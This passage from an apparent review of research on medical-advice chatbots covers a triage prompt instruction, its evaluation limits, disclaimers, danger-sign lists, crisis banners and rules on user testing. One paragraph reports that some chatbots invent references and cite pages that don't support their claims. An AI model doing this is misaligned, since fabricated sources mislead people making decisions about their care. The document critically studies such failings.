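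An overall score of 67.6% is still below the 71% a program would get by recognising both emergencies and sending everyone else to a doctor. That program would never advise self-care, though, so the scores understate how useful the better prompts are. In the German trial, Ada also helped people most with self-care cases. The set had only two emergencies, too few to show that advising self-care more often is safe. Kopka and Feufel tested no lay people and say that the effect on users' decisions needs its own study.

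Hua and colleagues' "entry-to-care" instruction addresses an earlier stage, when a person sends a vague message and gets advice before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Under this instruction, a chatbot responding to physical symptoms should first ask the few questions most likely to change its assessment of urgency. It should then say plainly whether anything the person plans to do, such as sleeping it off, is unsafe. Next, it should recommend a level of care without sending everyone to the emergency department. Finally, it should write a short summary for the person to read to a clinician or telephone triage line.

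The team ran its four scripted cases on the same three models with and without this instruction. Without it, 9 of 12 conversations included advice on home care before the patient had answered any question, and with it none did. The instruction also raised the number of first replies that asked at least three useful questions from 8 to 12, and the number of conversations that included a summary for the clinician from 0 to 10.

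These gains partly reflect how the conversations were scored. The team scored four areas that matched the four steps of the instruction, so the results mostly show that the models followed it. The researchers counted summaries without judging whether a clinician would find them useful, and they ran each case only once per model and condition.

Models that asked more questions did not always ask the right ones. In the vomiting case, where the danger came from diabetes and a missed insulin injection, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply, even with the instruction. Because a fixed script would reveal the diabetes later anyway, the researchers repeated this case and the one about a sore leg with a language model playing a patient who answered only what the chatbot asked. They concluded that the instruction changed the order of the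 conversation but did not reliably bring out the decisive facts.

A fixed list like the one in *SymptomAI* might do better here if it always included long-term illness and medicines. Nobody compared the two approaches, but a company could easily combine them, since both are just text added to its chatbot.

### Warnings, links and emergency messages

Chatbots and websites have long used a simpler safeguard, a warning that the information doesn't replace a doctor, but its use varies widely. In the audit of Google searches on pregnancy and baby care, 11% of the AI summaries contained a medical safeguard such as advice to consult a doctor. When Hua and colleagues asked ChatGPT about vomiting in July 2026, the reply contained no general disclaimer but listed reasons to seek urgent care the same day.

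A general disclaimer is the same for a cold and a heart attack, so it doesn't help the reader judge urgency. People who always follow it will see a doctor for every cold, and it has no effect on people who learn to skip it. A list of danger signs is more useful because readers learn from it when to change their plan, as they would from a doctor sending them home. But they have to work out for themselves which items apply to them. ChatGPT's list included "significant underlying medical conditions" as one item among several, so someone with diabetes has to read that far, think of diabetes as significant and connect it with an upset stomach.

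The audit counted safeguards but did not test whether they changed what readers did. Related experiments suggest that a warning that lowers trust in everything a chatbot writes would also put people off its good advice. Reis and colleagues found that believing AI was involved made people slightly less willing to follow advice. A safeguard that made people doubt only the bad advice would be better, but it is harder to design.

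Links to sources are supposed to let people check an answer, but some chatbots invent references, cited pages don't always support the claims, and few of the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's small survey had cross-checked the advice. None of the studies that counted bad references tested whether good ones lead people to better decisions about care.

An emergency message is the most direct warning, but it helps only if it appears and people follow it. The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health often did not appear when it should have. The models Hua and colleagues tested were less cautious when the patient's first message sounded harmless.

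People often don't plan to follow emergency advice, as was the case with Symptomate users who were advised to call an ambulance. The Symptomate study did not vary the wording of the advice. An experiment could test whether wording matters, for example by giving some users the reason for the urgency and others only the instruction.

### Rules on testing with users

In the European Union and the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. A company that sells diagnostic software may have to show that the intended users can operate it safely, which for a symptom checker can mean testing it with lay people. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot described this way can reach the public without the evidence a device would need, even though people ask it about their symptoms.

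Even a usability test would not necessarily show whether people choose the right level of care, since a person may find a chatbot easy to use, understand every sentence and still choose wrongly. The Oxford team has called for testing with real users before release, and Tzortziou Brown has called for larger, independent comparisons with current care. Both proposals therefore involve more than checking that people can work the tool.

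Such a test would not be hard for a company to run. *SymptomAI* showed that Google can randomly assign nearly 14,000 people to different versions of a chatbot inside an app. If the researchers had also asked everyone before and after the chat what care they planned to seek, splitting that many people into five equal groups could have revealed differences between versions of about four percentage points. Clinicians could then have reviewed a sample of the plans, as they did in Portugal, to judge whether the people who changed their minds were right to do so.
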